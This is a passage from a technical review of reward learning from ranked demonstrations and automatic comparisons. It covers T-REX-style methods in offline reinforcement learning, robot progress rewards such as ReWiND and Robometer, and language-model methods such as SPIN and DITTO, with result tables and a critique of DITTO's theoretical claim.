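| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Adding good demonstrations to comparisons raised the average in every task, and by a lot in Cliff Walking and Ant. Adding comparisons to good demonstrations helped in two tasks and hurt in two, and both gains were smaller than the uncertainty. The paper's text calls the full mixture best for Cliff Walking, but good and bad demonstrations without comparisons did better in its figures. Those figures also exclude up to three of the 16 runs as outliers. The paper's conclusion that combining types is often beneficial is therefore better supported for people who start with comparisons than for those who start with good demonstrations.

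Replacing good demonstrations with bad ones lowered the scores in Half Cheetah and Ant. An agent trained on the negative of the Half Cheetah reward mostly learns to run backwards, which a learner could probably rule out without seeing it demonstrated. Near misses, such as a spoon just past the mouth in Feeding, would be more informative.

LEOPARD always ranks good demonstrations above the agent's runs, which also makes it less suited to mediocre demonstrators. If the agent overtakes the demonstrator, some of these labels become wrong, and the labels on the agent's best runs are the most misleading. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar problem in Breakout, where automatic labels favouring a weak human player lowered the score. T-REX ranks demonstrations only against each other, so its labels stay correct when the agent improves. A developer with mediocre recordings could keep T-REX's ranking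 and have a person compare the agent's new runs with the best demonstration, as DemPref does.

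## Later uses in robot learning and language models

T-REX learned most tasks from about a dozen ranked demonstrations. Game studios, robotics laboratories and language-model developers have far more recordings, but few are scored. One later method learns a reward from a small, ranked share of the recordings and uses it to label the rest. Others take comparisons from time order, known failures or the learner's own output, so they don't need a judge.

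### Labelling a fixed dataset

In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) apply T-REX to offline reinforcement learning. They rank some of the recorded runs, fit a T-REX reward to the ranking and use it to label every state in the dataset. A standard offline algorithm, TD3+BC, then trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated value while staying close to the recorded ones. The researchers work at the game company Electronic Arts and aim the method at game development, where recordings of players are plentiful but a reward for good play is hard to write.

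The tests of TROFI used recordings of three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. ORIL, a rival method, learns its reward from expert demonstrations, which TROFI doesn't need.

| Recorded data | TROFI | True reward | ORIL | Cloning | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
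| Medium skill | 70.7 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 26.0 | 37.8 |
| Training history up to medium skill | 61.4 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 20.9 | 27.5 |
| Medium and expert | 101.1 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
| Expert | 105.9 | 105.6 | 48.2 | 90.9 | 40.0 |
| All 12 datasets | 84.8 | 82.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

TROFI did about as well as training with the true reward. Training with a constant reward gave less than half the score, so results on these datasets depend on the reward, unlike results on several of the datasets that Shin and colleagues examined.

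The researchers also trained an agent to find its way through a city in a 3D game. The agent scored 34.5 with TROFI, 34.4 with the true reward, 33.8 with behavioral cloning, and 33.1 with a constant reward. Because even a constant reward did nearly as well, this result is weak evidence that a ranking can replace a hand-written reward in a real game.

Ranking fewer runs made little difference on the simulated robots. The average score was 80.0 with every run ranked, 82.3 with half of them, 80.9 with 10% and 80.3 with 5%. For one Hopper dataset, 5% is only 10 runs. Sestini and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that most of the reward in these tasks comes from moving forward fast, and a few ranked runs are enough to learn this.

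The 84.8 in the table comes from picking the share of ranked runs that scored best on each dataset. A user without the true reward couldn't make that choice. With any single share, TROFI scores slightly below the true reward.

On some datasets, TROFI still clearly outperformed training on the true reward, such as the medium-skill HalfCheetah data, where it scored 55.1 to 48.2. TD3+BC's value estimates followed the learned reward more closely than the true one. Rescaling the true reward also improved the policy, so part of TROFI's advantage was that its reward values were easier to learn from.

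All the rankings came from true returns. To imitate human mistakes, the researchers swapped the positions of 20% of the ranked runs. On HalfCheetah's mixed data, the score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

TROFI did badly on 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand, averaging 10.7 against 58.9 for behavior cloning. Training with the true reward did no better, averaging 10.3. Replacing the policy-training algorithm, TD3+BC, with another offline algorithm, IQL, raised TROFI's average to 49.0, so most of the failure came from policy training rather than the learned reward.

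### Time order inside a robot video

T-REX's time-based ranking placed later runs of an improving learner above earlier ones. *Rank2Reward* (2024) applied the same idea to the frames within a single successful demonstration. It trains a network to order the frames, using a preference model much like T-REX's, on the assumption that a competent robot gets closer to its goal with every step.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict progress directly. Frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames has the target $t/T$, and every frame of a video that doesn't match the written instruction has the target 0. The network learns from about 356,000 recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data, plus about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks on the user's own robot.

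Successful videos don't show what failure looks like, so ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing videos backwards. A reversed video of a robot grasping a cup looks like the robot dropping it. If a ten-frame video runs forward to frame 6 and then back to frame 3, its targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on failed, nearly successful and successful runs of 17 new simulated tasks. The rank correlation between predicted reward and actual quality was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. VLC, a rival method that learns only that later frames should score higher, had a correlation of −0.18, although its rewards rose as expected over successful videos.

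The network could also use the frame count as a shortcut. When the researchers gave it the position of every frame, its predictions on successful videos improved, but the correlation on mixed runs fell to 0.71. Bayesian REX's Breakout embedding had a similar weakness because it included features that tracked elapsed time.

ReWiND still assumes that successful demonstrations progress at a steady rate, but it no longer assumes that later frames are always better, since its targets fall over time in rewound videos.

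Even good demonstrations make only roughly steady progress. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time-based labels for a robot handling cloth. In one run, the grasp slipped and the cloth wrinkled again, but the time-based label kept rising. The corrected labels showed a loss of progress in 13.4% of frames, yet still had a correlation of 0.98 with time. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) reports that a network trained on time-based labels learned nothing usable from motions that retrace their own path, because each image appeared once with a low label and once with a high one.

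### Comparisons between successes and failures

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress labels with comparisons between whole trajectories. Its dataset has 1.06 million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. A failed attempt may advance, stall and slip back, so a progress label for each frame would be hard to define. Labeling the whole attempt as worse than a success is much easier.

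The model starts from a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It learns to predict progress on expert demonstrations, to detect success and to pick the better of two videos. The comparisons come from three sources:

- A successful run ranks above a failed one, or a run with more progress above one with less.
- A run that follows the instruction ranks above a run of a different task.
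- A forward video ranks above a rewound version of itself.

Building these pairs required no new human judgements. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model, unlike a T-REX reward, can't use length as a sign of quality.

Robometer therefore keeps the steady-progress assumption for expert demonstrations but drops it for failures. It also drops the assumption for some successful recordings, including 108,118 from one humanoid dataset, and uses them only for comparisons, because the time between finishing the task and stopping the camera varied too much.

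The next table shows what the comparisons added in scenes the model had not seen. The last column is the share of pairs of runs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful runs | Ranking of failed, partial and successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

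The ranking score doubled while the correlation with time hardly changed. A developer who checked only whether rewards rise during successful videos would have missed the improvement. The 2026 survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* makes the more general point that time order, preference accuracy and policy performance test different properties.

### Results on real robots

Robometer's main competitor was RoboReward, a model that scores a whole run from 1 to 5. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from videos of successful runs by pairing them with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. Together with robot runs scored by humans, these made up 45,072 training examples. Training without the artificial failures raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

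The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning on each reward. The tasks and robots differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Reward | Task | Before | After | After training on another reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Average of five two-armed tasks | 12% | 68% | 10% (VLC) |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% (human) |
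| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% (human) |
| Robometer | One-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% (RoboReward, 4 billion) |
| Robometer | Two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% (RoboReward, 4 billion) |

Robometer's one-stage result took at most 45 minutes of practice, and ReWiND's took an hour. In the ReWiND tests, a person told the robot when it had succeeded, while Robometer detected success itself and people only reset the scene. RoboReward did worse in the Robometer tests because it often gave the top score for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

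Learned rewards are still worse than rewards given by a person, as the two RoboReward tasks show. Liang and colleagues add that Robometer can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the effect is visible, and that it may misjudge rare kinds of failure.

Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the final policy's performance in simulation. Tien and colleagues, however, had found policies that failed even though their reward models were more than 90% accurate on held-out pairs. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues rewarded only complete runs and fine-tuned a policy that already imitated demonstrations, which leaves less room for strange behaviour.

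Some robot projects still ask people for comparisons. In *CLIFT* (2026), researchers collected human preferences on 100 pairs of humanoid-robot runs, deliberately including failed attempts. A vision-language model proposed rewards for the runs, and the preferences determined which proposals were kept to train a reusable reward model.

### Treating a written demonstration as the winner

For a language model, a demonstration is an answer written by a person. Developers usually train the model to imitate such answers, a form of behavioural cloning known as supervised fine-tuning. Two methods from 2024, SPIN and DITTO, also use these answers to create preferences. They generate the model's own answer to the same prompt, then label the human's answer as better.

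Both then train on a form of T-REX's pairwise loss. If $y^w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y^l$ the other one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy. In DITTO this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward network. The "return" of an answer is α times the log of how much more likely the model has become to write it. With α = 1, suppose training doubles the probability of the human's answer and halves that of the model's. The difference in returns is log 4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

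SPIN repeats the process with new answers and replaces the reference copy with the latest model each round. It uses thousands of demonstrations and aims to match them. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the target as a "demonstration-level policy".

### DITTO

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed DITTO to learn one person's style from fewer than ten examples:

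1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write several answers to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations first, then the latest model's answers, then those of each earlier version.
4. Train on pairs from this ranking. In each batch, 70% compare a demonstration with the latest answers, 20% compare a demonstration with older answers, and 10% compare two versions of the model.
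5. Repeat from step 2, keeping the same reference copy.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which of two methods' outputs sounded more like the author. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
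| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral with the examples in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |

SPIN was designed for far more than seven examples, which put it at a disadvantage. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four demonstration emails and judged new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant won 46.9%. Many participants were PhD students familiar with prompting.

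Generating all the model's answers at the start of training, rather than throughout it, lowered DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts from 70.1% to 57.3%. Updating the reference copy, as SPIN does, lowered it to 45.8%.

The comparisons between versions assume that the model improves every round, the same time-order assumption that T-REX makes. But performance fell by 3.4% in the second round and declined after more than six rounds. The between-version pairs are a small part of each batch, though, and removing them lowered performance by only two percentage points.

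One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of the original model's answers to compare preferences with demonstrations. Training on those labels performed far worse than DITTO with four demonstrations. The labels helped when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 still did not match DITTO. This test involved only one person. The result is consistent with the earlier point about coverage, because choosing between two answers that both sound wrong gives little information about the style the person wants.

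### Can DITTO outperform its demonstrator?

Shaikh and colleagues adapt Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper to argue that it can. As in that theorem, $J$ stands for expected reward. Write $\mathrm{KL}$ for the divergence between two models' answers. The best policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $J^*$ is that maximum. By their lemma, the learned model $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations if

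$$J^*-J(D) > \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For this objective, however, any model satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)=J^*-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Substituting this turns the condition into $J(\hat\pi)>J(D)$, which is the lemma's conclusion. The lemma is correct, but it applies to a model trained by any method and gives no reason to expect DITTO to meet the condition.

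DITTO's ranking also assumes that the demonstrator is the policy with the highest expected reward. Under that assumption, no model can outperform the demonstrator on average, which conflicts with the claim that DITTO can. D-REX assumed only that the demonstrator was better than random behaviour.

The experiments show that DITTO imitates well from a few examples, but they also don't settle whether it writes better than the person who supplied them. GPT-4 judged resemblance to the author, and the participants compared the methods' outputs with one another instead of with their own emails.

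### When the automatic label is wrong

As with LEOPARD, the automatic label is wrong once the model's answer is as good as the demonstration. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets, in which a demonstration might use SUM(A1:A5) where the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Both give the same result, but SPIN penalises the model's version as an error. According to the paper, this produces contradictory training signals and makes ordinary SPIN fail at writing formulas.

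The mistake is probably rarer when the goal is a personal style. Participants in the DITTO study changed nearly half of GPT-4's draft when they wrote their demonstrations, which suggests that they preferred their own versions. But neither result gives an error rate, and the rate will change during training. A judge who can no longer tell the model's answers from the demonstrations would choose the model's answer about half the time, so about half the automatic labels would be wrong.

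Those errors largely cancel when a method only aims to match the demonstrations, because similar answers appear equally often as winners and losers, but this also stalls training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) shows that SPIN's loss becomes a constant when the model's answers match the demonstrations, and proposes training on triplets of answers to keep it stable. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) trains each new model against answers from up to three earlier versions, much as DITTO reuses old answers.

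Older answers are more likely to be worse than the demonstration, so labeling the demonstration as better is more likely to be correct. Older answers don't help when the model writes something better than the demonstration. FormulaSPIN addresses this error by running the formulas, so that training can distinguish a formula that gives the wrong result from a correct one written differently. There is no such test for an email, so a person would have to compare the two versions.
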